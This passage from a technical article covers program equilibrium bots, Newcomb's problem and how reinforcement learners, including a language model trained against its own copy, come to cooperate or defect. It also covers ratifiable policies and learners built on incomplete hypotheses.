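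The reader's counterexample is a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound. PrudentBot nevertheless treats it differently from FairBot. To show that this program defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot finds no proof and defects. Two programs can therefore both be called "FairBot" with good reason and still get different results against the same opponent. The counterexample comes from an informal comment, not a published result, but it is easy to verify.

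### Predicting by simulation

Simulation requires much less of the predictor. The predictor runs the opponent's program with its own code as input, then copies the resulting move. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a completed simulation is a kind of proof, because it establishes by computation what the program does. Simulation also works on a neural network that nobody can analyse.

If each program predicts the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever returns a move. A proof search avoids this regress because it can prove a fact about a program without running it to the end.

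*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simple repair, which later work calls ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. If two of these programs meet, they still simulate each other, but each level has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further. Each level above then copies that cooperation, up to the two real programs, which both cooperate.

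The chain of simulations has no fixed maximum length, but it ends with probability 1. Its expected length is 1/ε calls, counting the original program. When ε = 0.05, the average is 20 calls, and about 0.6% of chains exceed 100. A smaller ε makes the program cooperate less often with defectors but run more slowly, with an average of 100 calls when ε = 0.01.

Defectors gain something from this program, but usually not enough to make defection worthwhile. Against an agent that always defects, it plays C with probability ε, so the agent expects

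11ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 10ε.

Cooperating is the best reply as long as ε is below 0.9. An agent that always cooperates gets 10. With ε = 0.05, an agent that always defects expects 1.5, and one that cooperates 95% of the time expects 9.575, so randomising doesn't help either.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, the strategy of the copying predictor, and the conditions for cooperation have the same form. Against that predictor, an agent with discount factor γ had a reason to cooperate when 10γ was at least 1. Here the condition is that 10(1 − ε) is at least 1, so 1 − ε takes the place of γ. The program in effect simulates a repeated game, although the real game has only one round.

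Like tit-for-tat, ε-grounded FairBot loses a little by cooperating first. Its expected payoff against DefectBot is 1 − ε, or 0.95 in the example, slightly less than the 1 it could get by always defecting. The proof-based FairBot doesn't lose this payoff.

Jessica Taylor had earlier suggested a similar program called NicerBot. It consults a reflective oracle instead of running its opponent. This oracle is an idealised device that can report how likely a program is to cooperate, even if that program also consults the oracle. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. This is true of the version that the post describes, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's. If ε = 0.05, an opponent can cooperate 95% of the time, still receive full cooperation, and expect 10.05. But NicerBot could instead use Oesterheld's method, cooperating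 with probability ε and otherwise matching its opponent's probability of cooperating. Any defection by the opponent would then lower NicerBot's rate of cooperation, and the objection would no longer apply.

### Do the different programs cooperate with each other?

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that two programs can usually cooperate even if their programmers chose different methods for achieving cooperation. Suppose FairBot meets ε-grounded FairBot. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. And if FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying. So a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would guarantee that it does. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

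PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot require only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. The table shows the move each program on the left makes against each opponent, with ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.95.

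| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C | D | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot** | D | D | C | C | C |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | C | D (95%) | C | C | C |

Oesterheld also includes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply that its opponent cooperates too. This program cooperates with all three programs on the left of the table, while the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

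With three or more players, the simulation method can set off an exponentially growing number of simulations. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every call leads on average to 2(1 − ε) more, or 1.9 when ε = 0.05. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence. Each program uses the sequence to decide how deep its simulations will go, then passes on a shortened sequence so that the simulated programs stop sooner. With shared randomness, their programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome that programs comparing each other's text can.

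### What Newcomb's predictor needs

Newcomb's predictor avoids the regress if only it reads code. The agent's program never calls the predictor, so one simulation is enough and ε is unnecessary. Oesterheld makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "run the other program and copy it" works well if its author submits it first and the other player then responds. The regress returns if the agent tries to run the predictor, and the predictor may also fail if the agent has more computing power.

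To be right every time, the predictor needs to know everything that affects the agent's choice. This includes any randomness and, in a repeated game, the history of earlier rounds and the agent's memory. Cooper and colleagues treat a program that randomises as a deterministic program with an extra input, a sequence of random numbers. Given the same code, history and random numbers, it always makes the same move. A predictor can therefore be perfect if the agent is deterministic or if the predictor sees the random numbers the agent will use.

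Many programs get their "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and a predictor that knows the seed can reproduce them. If the agent instead measures physical noise after the predictor has filled the box, the predictor cannot learn the result by reading the agent's code. The predictor then needs a rule for agents that it can predict only in part, such as an agent that takes one box with probability 0.9.

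| The predictor's rule | Chance that the box is full | Chance that the predictor is right | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the agent's random bits and match its move | 0.9 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Simulate once with fresh random bits | 0.9 | 0.82 | 9.1 |
| Fill the box only if C is certain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fill the box if C is more likely than D | 1 | 0.9 | 10.1 |

Nozick's predictor follows the third rule, and so does a FairBot that must prove that the agent cooperates for every value of its random bits. These predictors are the harshest for an agent that randomises even slightly.

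A predictor that simulates the agent with fresh random bits gives it the same expected payoff as one that sees its actual bits, even though the simulating predictor is wrong 18% of the time. The two are equal because each box adds a fixed amount in the running example's payoffs, so only the overall frequency of each matters. If the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, the agent would expect 2.8 from the predictor that sees its bits and 2.89 from the one that simulates it. It would still do better by always cooperating, which would earn it 3.

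The last rule is more accurate than a single fresh simulation, but it gives the agent a reason to defect some of the time. An agent that takes one box just over half the time always finds the box full, so its expected payoff is nearly 10.5. A single fresh simulation removes this reason to defect because it predicts cooperation with the same probability that the agent cooperates.

A predictor may also have only part of the agent's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution is the same for every opponent, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If it always identifies the opponent, the program has the opponent's full source code. In their experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to persist in equilibrium and caused more to emerge when more successful programs spread.

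An agent whose author knows the predictor's rule can avoid the problem of randomness by always taking one box. A learning agent usually can't, because it has to try both moves to learn their payoffs.

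## Does ordinary reinforcement learning learn to take one box?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, keeps track of the rewards they earn, and shifts towards those that earn more. Such an agent learns to take one box if the predictor's move matches each of the agent's moves. If the predictor only cooperates as often as the agent does, without matching each move, the usual methods tend towards taking both boxes, which earns 1 per round instead of the 10 available.

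### Kosoy's claim

In an August 2019 comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will converge to one-boxing, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". She argued that the causal relationships in a learned model need not be physical ones, so a learner that picks actions by their apparent effects need not act like a causal decision theorist. The money is there whenever the learner takes one box, so the learner comes to treat taking one box as the cause of the money.

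Kosoy's broader objection was that decision theorists give the agent a finished model of the predictor and then ask what it should do, but a real agent has to learn its model from experience. She thinks learning a model and deciding what to do can't be separated, because a model only means something together with the algorithm that learns it.

Later in the same discussion she narrowed the claim. The agent will converge to taking one box if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, but to taking both if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code. By "converges" she means in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years gains little from choosing well a million years from now.

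### A predictor that matches each move

A simple learner keeps one number for each action, which is its estimate of what the action pays. After taking an action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff,

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but it sometimes explores by taking the other one. Researchers call methods of this kind value-based.

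Suppose the predictor always matches the agent's move. C then always earns a reward of 10, and D always earns 1. If α = 0.1 and both estimates start at 0, ten tries of each action bring the estimates to about 6.5 for C and 0.65 for D. The learner settles on C, as Kosoy said it would. If it keeps trying D in one round out of ten, it averages 9.1 per round.

If the predictor errs at a fixed rate, only the average payoff of each action changes. The learner settles on C if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. An evidential decision theorist has the same threshold, but the learner only compares the payoffs it has received from each action.

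In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen recast Newcomb's problem as a robot's choice between repairing and not repairing, and varied the predictor's accuracy. Their value-based learners came to favour the action with the higher expected utility.

They found the same in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and concluded that the agent's decision depends most on what the designer rewards and how those rewards are structured. For example, if both players have the payoffs from the running example, an agent rewarded with only its own payoff gains 1 by defecting, while an agent rewarded with the sum of the two payoffs loses 9.

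Kosoy's claim holds as long as the predictor correctly predicts the agent's moves. If the agent explores at random, the predictor has to know the random numbers the agent will use.

### A predictor that matches only the probability

Now suppose the predictor knows the agent's probability p of cooperating but not which move it will make this time. The predictor also cooperates with probability p, independently of the agent's actual move, as it would if it simulated the agent once with fresh random bits. The box is then full with probability p whichever move the agent makes, so C pays 10p on average and D pays 10p + 1.

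| Agent's probability of C | C pays | D pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D's payoff is 1 higher in every row. If the learner's estimates keep up with its policy, it takes D more often, which lowers p and therefore the payoffs of both actions. D's payoff is still 1 higher, so the learner keeps shifting towards D until it gets about 1 per round. The falling payoffs don't stop this shift, because they fall equally for both actions and the learner only compares the two.

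The average payoff is 9p + 1 against both this predictor and the one that matches each move. Every policy therefore earns the same average payoff against either predictor, but the same learner learns opposite moves against them.

Raising p changes the average payoff in two ways. It replaces some D moves with C moves, which lowers the payoff by 1 for each move replaced, and it makes the predictor fill the box more often, which adds 10 per unit of p. The net gain is −1 + 10 = 9 per unit of p. When the predictor responds only to p, a learner that compares actions measures only the −1. When the predictor matches each move, C yields 9 more than D, and the learner detects the full gain.

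A learner without memory also learns to defect against the predictor that copies its previous move. If the agent cooperates with a constant probability p, its previous move was C with probability p regardless of what it does now, so C again yields 10p on average and D yields 10p + 1. A learner can avoid this result if it keeps separate estimates for rounds that follow a C and rounds that follow a D, and also counts future payoffs. It can then learn that defecting now empties the box in the next round, and it will cooperate unless it discounts future payoffs heavily. This fits Kosoy's narrower claim about predictors that learn from past choices. Memory doesn't help in this way against a predictor that responds to the current policy, because a single D doesn't affect the next round.

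### Ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what value-based learners do in such problems generally in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Reinforcement learning theory usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* by letting both also depend on the agent's policy π, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, π), a reward function R(s, a, s′, π) and a discount factor γ.

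Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. One-boxing gives 10 with the probability that the policy one-boxes, and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing gives 15 with that same probability, and 5 otherwise. The predictor is the one that matches only the probability, and the transparent box holds 5 instead of 1. They note that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough to model the problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably.

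Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can predict the probability of each action. This reason holds only if the predictor lacks the seed. Otherwise, the learner again faces a predictor that matches each move.

Their central concept is ratifiability, taken from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected payoff, given that the agent follows that policy. Always cooperating fails this test in Newcomb's problem because the box is then always full, and D would pay 11 instead of 10. Any mixture of the two moves also fails, since D still pays 1 more than C. Always defecting passes because the box is then always empty, and C would pay 0 instead of 1. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore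 to always defect, which has a lower expected payoff than any other policy.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable. They assume that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, if the learner converged to a policy that sometimes takes an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank that action lower, and the learner would move away from the policy. The standard methods Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA satisfy the accuracy assumption if payoffs vary continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

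If a learner stops exploring some actions, it only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. So a learner that stopped trying D early may keep getting 10, but only because it never learned that D yields 11.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death has gone to whichever city he predicts the man will be in. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only strongly ratifiable policy.

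Bell and colleagues tested a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. This policy is again the only strongly ratifiable one. They used softmax learners, which favour actions with higher estimated values more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. They ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for most cooling schedules, and 510,000 trials for each schedule in a narrow range where the results changed sharply. The learners reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

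In other problems the learners may never settle. Bell and colleagues proved that a broad class of learners almost surely does not converge in a three-action problem they constructed. They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move as often as the agent does, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -10. In five runs each, softmax learners and learners that explore at a fixed rate kept cycling among the moves. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the cycling never ends, but they have not proved it.

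### Cooperation from out-of-date estimates

The theorem about ratifiable policies applies only to learners that converge, and some simple learners may not converge in Newcomb's problem either. For example, a learner might estimate each action's payoff as the average of everything that action has paid. If it takes the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, its p is always 0.9 or 0.1.

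Suppose the learner starts by favouring C. C yields 9 on average, and D yields 10 when the learner tries it, so the estimate for D gradually rises above the estimate for C and the learner switches to favouring D. The predictor then leaves the box empty more often, and D yields only 2. The estimate for D falls, while the estimate for C hardly changes because the learner rarely takes C, so the learner soon switches back. These movements balance when the learner favours C in about 98% of rounds, which gives it an average reward of about 9.

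If the learner instead starts out favouring D, then D yields 2 and C yields 1, so it keeps favouring D, barring some early luck. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners whose exploration dies away, any actions that each keep a lasting share of the choices in the long run must yield the same payoff when played constantly. Constant C yields 10 and constant D yields 1, so no lasting mixture is possible, but the result allows both nearly always C and nearly always D.

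So Kosoy's claim can hold even against a predictor that matches only the probability. But the learner cooperates here only because its estimates are out of date. A learner that changed its policy gradually enough to keep both estimates current would always estimate D's payoff as 1 higher than C's, and would end up defecting.

### A language model trained against its own copy

The 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 on a problem of this kind. Each of the 32 training prompts described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi and another instance with the same weights, reading the same prompt. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair decided whether to hold their prices or slash them. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognised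 the game.

Both players got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A player who defected alone got 2, or 10 in some of the prompts, and one who cooperated alone got −1. In each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to a prompt. Each response's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. Training made responses with above-average grades more likely and below-average ones less likely.

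With the smaller temptation, if the model cooperates with probability p, a response that cooperates earns 2p − 1 on average and one that defects earns 2p. At p = 0.9, cooperating earns 0.8, defecting earns 1.8, and the average over all responses is 0.9. The average always equals p, so the model would do best by always cooperating, but defecting earns 1 more at every value of p. This is the structure of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that matches the model's probability of cooperating but not its individual choices, a comparison the post also makes. In an actual group of 16, defecting earns 17/15 more than cooperating, rather than 1 more, because a cooperator is never paired with itself.

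The prompts with a temptation of 10 match Newcomb's problem less closely, because the gain from defecting depends on what the other instance does, while the sum in the transparent box is fixed. The average payoff is 9p − 8p², which is highest when the model cooperates about 56% of the time. Both instances would therefore benefit from some defection, but training that compares responses still pushes p all the way to 0.

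The author trained the model for 70 steps, until its behaviour stopped changing. According to a commenter's figures, its average reward fell from 0.95 to 0.001. In sample responses to the stallholder prompt, Kimi at first reasoned that its copy would do whatever it did, and held its price. By the end of training, it argued that slashing its price was the dominant strategy.

The same commenter thought that a training method which lowers the reward must be badly broken. Others replied that the method does improve the model's results against a fixed opponent, but doesn't account for the opponent changing along with the model.

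Another commenter applied this to Newcomb's problem. Let x be 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both, so the reward is 10p − x plus a constant. All responses in a group share the same p, so those with x = 0 get higher rewards, and training lowers p. The argument covers methods that adjust the policy directly without estimating the value of each action. Bell and colleagues did not study these methods.

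The training also changed Kimi's stated views. When asked an open question about which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory. On 130 questions from a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory, 24 of its answers changed from one that only evidential theory supports to one that only causal theory supports, and 2 changed in the opposite direction. In 20 tries before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 tries afterwards.

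Defecting in this game doesn't by itself show that an agent reasons causally. According to the post, an evidential decision theorist who knew their own p exactly would also defect, because they would learn nothing more from their choice about what their copy will do. The changed answers to other questions are better evidence of a broader shift, but one commenter doubted that a language model has a single preference among decision theories to report.

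The author claims only that such an effect is possible. The experiment used one model and prompts that closely mirrored the dilemma, and it was designed to make the effect easy to detect. There is no good estimate of how large the effect would be when training commercial models. For comparison, the author also asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. That theory is a rival of causal decision theory and favours one-boxing.

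### Learners that don't compare actions

A learner can avoid the trap by rating whole policies. It could keep p at 0.9 for a thousand rounds, then at 0.1 for another thousand, and compare the average payoffs, which would be about 9.1 and 1.9. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider. They also suggest training a network to estimate what a policy will earn, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is. Trying policies one at a time is easy when a policy is a single number, but it soon takes a very large number of rounds when the agent has many situations to deal with.

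Commenters on the Kimi post proposed evolution strategies, which make many slightly altered versions of a network and favour those that score well. If each version faces a predictor or a copy that responds to that version's altered weights, versions that cooperate more can score higher.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a different kind of agent, which considers hypotheses that each consist of a recommended action and a promised payoff. If a hypothesis's promised payoff keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing that hypothesis. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the results fall further and further short of the promised payoffs. In the long run, the agent must not, on average, expect more than it earns.

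When such an agent faces a predictor that matches each move, the hypothesis "take one box and get 10" holds every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent has to expect at least 10. Its expectations can't be too high on average, so it must also earn 10 on average, which requires taking one box nearly always. The hypothesis "take both boxes and get 11" fails its tests, because the agent gets 1 whenever it takes both.

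Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that these agents learn to take one box. Their theorem requires an action that guarantees its payoff whenever the agent takes it. Taking one box meets this condition if the predictor matches each move, or if the agent is deterministic and the predictor can tell what it will do. If the agent randomises and the predictor matches only the probability, taking one box does not guarantee its payoff, and the theorem does not apply. The result also concerns only the average in the limit, so it does not bound how long the agent might take to learn.

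The theory never uses the reward that an untaken action would have yielded. Learners that minimise regret do use it, and they calculate it by holding the other player's move fixed. When the box is full, such a learner calculates that taking both boxes would have yielded 11 instead of 10. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that regret learning necessarily converges to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

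Kosoy's own proposal is a learner whose hypotheses may leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified. The learner chooses its policy by the payoff that a hypothesis guarantees. Aryal and colleagues built a small learner of this kind in 2026 and report that it makes the optimal choice in Newcomb's problem.

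## What is an incomplete hypothesis, and what does it guarantee?

An incomplete hypothesis specifies some features of an environment's behaviour and leaves the rest open. An agent can use one even if the whole environment is too complex for it to model. The hypothesis guarantees the payoff that the agent can secure in the worst case consistent with the hypothesis. A patient enough learner can earn, on average, at least the payoff guaranteed by any true hypothesis it considers.

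### Why a Bayesian learner needs the truth among its hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything the learner might observe after any sequence of moves. The learner assigns each hypothesis a prior weight, and after every observation it multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner's forecasts come to match it. Otherwise, the weight builds up on whichever false hypothesis fits least badly, and the learner can become certain of it.

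This can lose the learner most of its reward in the running example. Suppose that every hypothesis on the list gives the opaque box a fixed probability of being full, whatever the learner does, while the real predictor matches each of the learner's moves. Taking both boxes is worth 1 more than taking one under every hypothesis, so the learner always takes both and always finds the opaque box empty. The learner shifts its weight to the hypothesis that the box is never full. That hypothesis fits every observation, but the learner earns 1 per round instead of the 10 it would earn by taking only the opaque box.

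Adding the matching predictor to the list would solve this case, but a predictor that simulates the agent may be too complex to add. A learner that works through a thousand hypotheses every round needs more computing time than any one of them does. A predictor that runs the learner needs at least as much time as the learner, so it cannot be one of the thousand. Appel and Kosoy (2025) make a similar point in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* about the physical world, which is far more complex than any agent in it.

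The same difficulty arises when two learners face each other. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If Bob's strategy is outside the class, Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because a Bayesian's prior has to give the true strategy at least some probability. Kosoy and Pathak consider it open, despite recent progress with reflective oracles, the idealised devices that NicerBot consults.

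### Sets of distributions

An incomplete hypothesis h assigns each action x a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes, whereas a complete hypothesis assigns each action a single distribution. The environment satisfies h if, in every round, the outcome comes from some distribution in the set for the agent's action. That distribution may change from round to round, depend on the entire history, and follow no pattern the agent could learn.

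The guaranteed value of h is

V(h) = max over x of [ min over P in h(x) of the expected payoff of x under P ].

The minimum finds the worst case for each action, and the maximum picks the action whose worst case is best. In a game with many rounds, the maximum is over the agent's policies and the minimum is over all the environments h allows.

The hypothesis "whenever the agent takes only the opaque box, that box is full" is incomplete because it leaves open what the box holds when the agent takes both boxes.

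| The agent's move | What the hypothesis allows | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| C | a full box | 10 |
| D | a full or an empty box, with any probabilities | 1 |

The guaranteed value is 10, and the best policy is C. A predictor that matches every move satisfies this hypothesis, and so does one that fills the box every time. The agent doesn't need to know which of them it faces or be able to simulate either. By contrast, the hypothesis that allows everything guarantees 0 for C and 1 for D, so its value is 1, which an agent can always secure by defecting.

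Decision theorists were using sets of distributions, which they call credal sets, long before these were applied to predictors. The sets represent uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates them with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No single probability explains this if they value money linearly, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on one urn must add up to $100, which makes equally valued bets worth $50 each. Someone who allows any probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 for the second urn, and values each bet by its lowest expected value, would value both bets on that urn at $40 and both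 bets on the first at $50.

Kosoy requires the sets to be closed and convex, so a set containing two distributions also contains every mixture of them. This loses no generality, because a mixture's expected payoff lies between those of its components, so adding mixtures never changes the worst case.

An agent that chooses by the worst case doesn't have to believe that the world is hostile. Kosoy describes the opponent in the calculation as a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty that has no probabilities. This caution has a downside, which Aryal and colleagues measured. Their agents chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. The cautious agent assigned no probability to its world being risky, while a Bayesian agent did.

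When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian's prior put the figure at 1%, its median regret (its shortfall from the best policy for the actual world) was about 610, against 9.6 for the cautious agent. With the right prior, the Bayesian did as well as the cautious agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6 and a well-informed Bayesian's was 0.4. Worst-case reasoning therefore protects well against a badly wrong prior, but it can add much more regret for an agent that has good reason to trust its prior. Under the one-box hypothesis above, it adds no regret, because the hypothesis specifies the exact payoff of C.

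### A learner that tries the best guarantee first

An agent still has to find out which of its hypotheses are true. Kosoy proposed the idea behind a simple learner that does this in a repeated game whose payoffs it knows. The learner starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the other player and gives each a prior weight. For simplicity, the hypotheses contain no probabilities and only specify which moves the other player might make.

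A hypothesis can use a finite number of states to keep track of the past. It has a starting state, a rule for the next state, and a list of the moves the other player may make in each state after each move by the agent. For example, the hypothesis that the other player uses tit-for-tat needs two states, one for each move the agent may have made last. It is complete because it allows only one move at a time. An incomplete hypothesis allows several moves in at least one state.

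The learner proceeds as follows.

1. Keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the play so far.
2. Among these, find the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value. If several tie, pick one at random in proportion to their prior weights.
3. Work out the best policy for that hypothesis, and follow it until the other player makes a move that the hypothesis excludes.
4. Return to step 1.

The set always includes the hypothesis that allows everything. No observation can refute it, so the learner never runs out of hypotheses.

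The learner assumes the worst outcome each hypothesis allows, then acts on the hypothesis that guarantees the most. "The box is always full" guarantees 11, so the learner tries it before "the box is full whenever I take one box", which guarantees 10. It takes both boxes, and a single empty box refutes the first hypothesis. Theorists call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the hypothesis it tries is true, the learner earns a high payoff, and if the hypothesis fails, the learner knows it is false and doesn't need to try it again. A false hypothesis may also never fail, because the learner's policy never leads to the situation in which it is wrong. This does no harm, since the learner still earns at least what the hypothesis guarantees.

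### What this learner earns

To compare payoffs over an endless game, let

u = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the payoffs in successive rounds. The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted total into an average, so an agent that gets 10 in every round has u = 10. If the other player's behaviour satisfies a hypothesis h in the learner's set, then

lim min u ≥ lim V(h, γ) as γ approaches 1,

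where the minimum is over all the behaviour that h allows. In other words, a very patient learner does at least as well as an agent that knew from the beginning that h was true and played its best policy. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the inequality holds for each of them, so the one with the highest guaranteed value sets the standard. A learner whose set includes "the box is full whenever I take one box" will average at least 10 in the limit if that hypothesis is true.

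The result requires the set of hypotheses to be finite and h to have positive prior weight. The hypotheses must also be *resettable*, meaning that the agent can return to the starting state from any other state. Weaker conditions would do, but resettability keeps the proof simple. GRIM shows why some such condition is necessary. Its punishment never ends, so the hypothesis that describes it has no way back to the start. If a learner tests "the other player always cooperates" by defecting once against GRIM, it can get no more than 1 in any later round, instead of 10, even after it learns that the hypothesis is false.

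The proof starts from the fact that a true hypothesis h never fails, so h always remains available. Every hypothesis the learner follows therefore guarantees at least as much as h. The learner can fall short of V(h) only if a false hypothesis yields less than its guarantee before it fails.

Suppose the learner is following a false hypothesis g, and play returns to a state of g it has already visited. The learner's policy depends only on the state, so it will make the same moves again. Since g allows all of the other player's moves in this cycle, it also allows an environment in which the cycle repeats forever. If the cycle's average reward were lower than g guarantees, that environment would hold the policy below its guaranteed value, which is a contradiction. The learner therefore loses almost nothing during cycles. The argument needs a correction because the cycle may begin away from the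 starting state, but resettability keeps that correction small.

The rounds outside cycles can go badly, but there are few of them, because g has a limited number of states to pass through before one recurs. Let M be the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them, and R the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Adding up the losses gives

u ≥ V(h) − 3(1 − γ)MN²R.

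The last term vanishes as γ approaches 1, but for any fixed γ the bound can be very weak. With 10 hypotheses of at most 5 states each and the running example's payoffs, the possible loss is 8,250 × (1 − γ). When γ = 0.9 this is 825, which is meaningless because payoffs in the game never exceed 11. The possible loss falls below 1 only when γ is above about 0.99988. The learner may do far better than this in practice, since the proof assumes the worst at every step, but the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for extremely patient agents.

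The learner can also handle an infinite collection of hypotheses. All the resettable hypotheses of this kind fit into one infinite list, and the learner can consider only the first few, including more of them when γ is closer to 1. If the number grows slowly enough, the guarantee extends to every hypothesis on the list. But the learner then has to know γ in advance to decide how many to consider. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy favored "anytime" algorithms, which do not depend on γ. Whether this learner has an anytime version is an open question.

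### XOR blackmail

A hypothesis can fit everything the agent ever observes and still have no effect on what the agent does. Kosoy's example is XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail. A predictor knows whether the agent's house will have termites and whether the agent would pay if it received a letter demanding money. The predictor sends the letter if the house will have termites or the agent would pay, but not both.

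Suppose termites appear in 10% of rounds and cost 100, and the letter demands 10. An agent that refuses to pay gets the letter only when it has termites, and it loses 10 per round on average. An agent that pays gets the letter only when it has no termites. It pays 10 in 90% of rounds and loses 100 in the rest, for an average loss of 19. Paying never prevents termites, so refusing is the better policy.

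A learner that compares actions wrongly learns to pay, because in the rounds when a letter arrives, paying is always followed by a loss of 10 and refusing by a loss of 100. Evidential decision theory recommends paying for the same reason, while causal decision theory recommends refusing. Kosoy chose this problem as a counterpart to Newcomb's, where she considers the evidential answer the successful one.

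She then compared two incomplete hypotheses, in which p is the probability of termites and c is their cost.

| | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Guaranteed value | With p = 0.1 and c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Φ₁** | Termites appear with probability p, whatever the agent does | When letters arrive | −pc | −10 |
| **Φ₂** | If the agent pays, there are no termites | Whether a letter arrives, and what happens if the agent doesn't pay | −c | −100 |

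The best policy under Φ₁ is to refuse, since paying adds a cost and leaves the chance of termites unchanged. Φ₂ guarantees only −100, because an agent can pay only if it gets a letter, and in the worst case Φ₂ allows, no letter ever comes and the house has termites every time. A learner that also has Φ₁ never acts on Φ₂, even though Φ₂ seems to favour paying and no observation will ever refute it, since termites never follow a payment.

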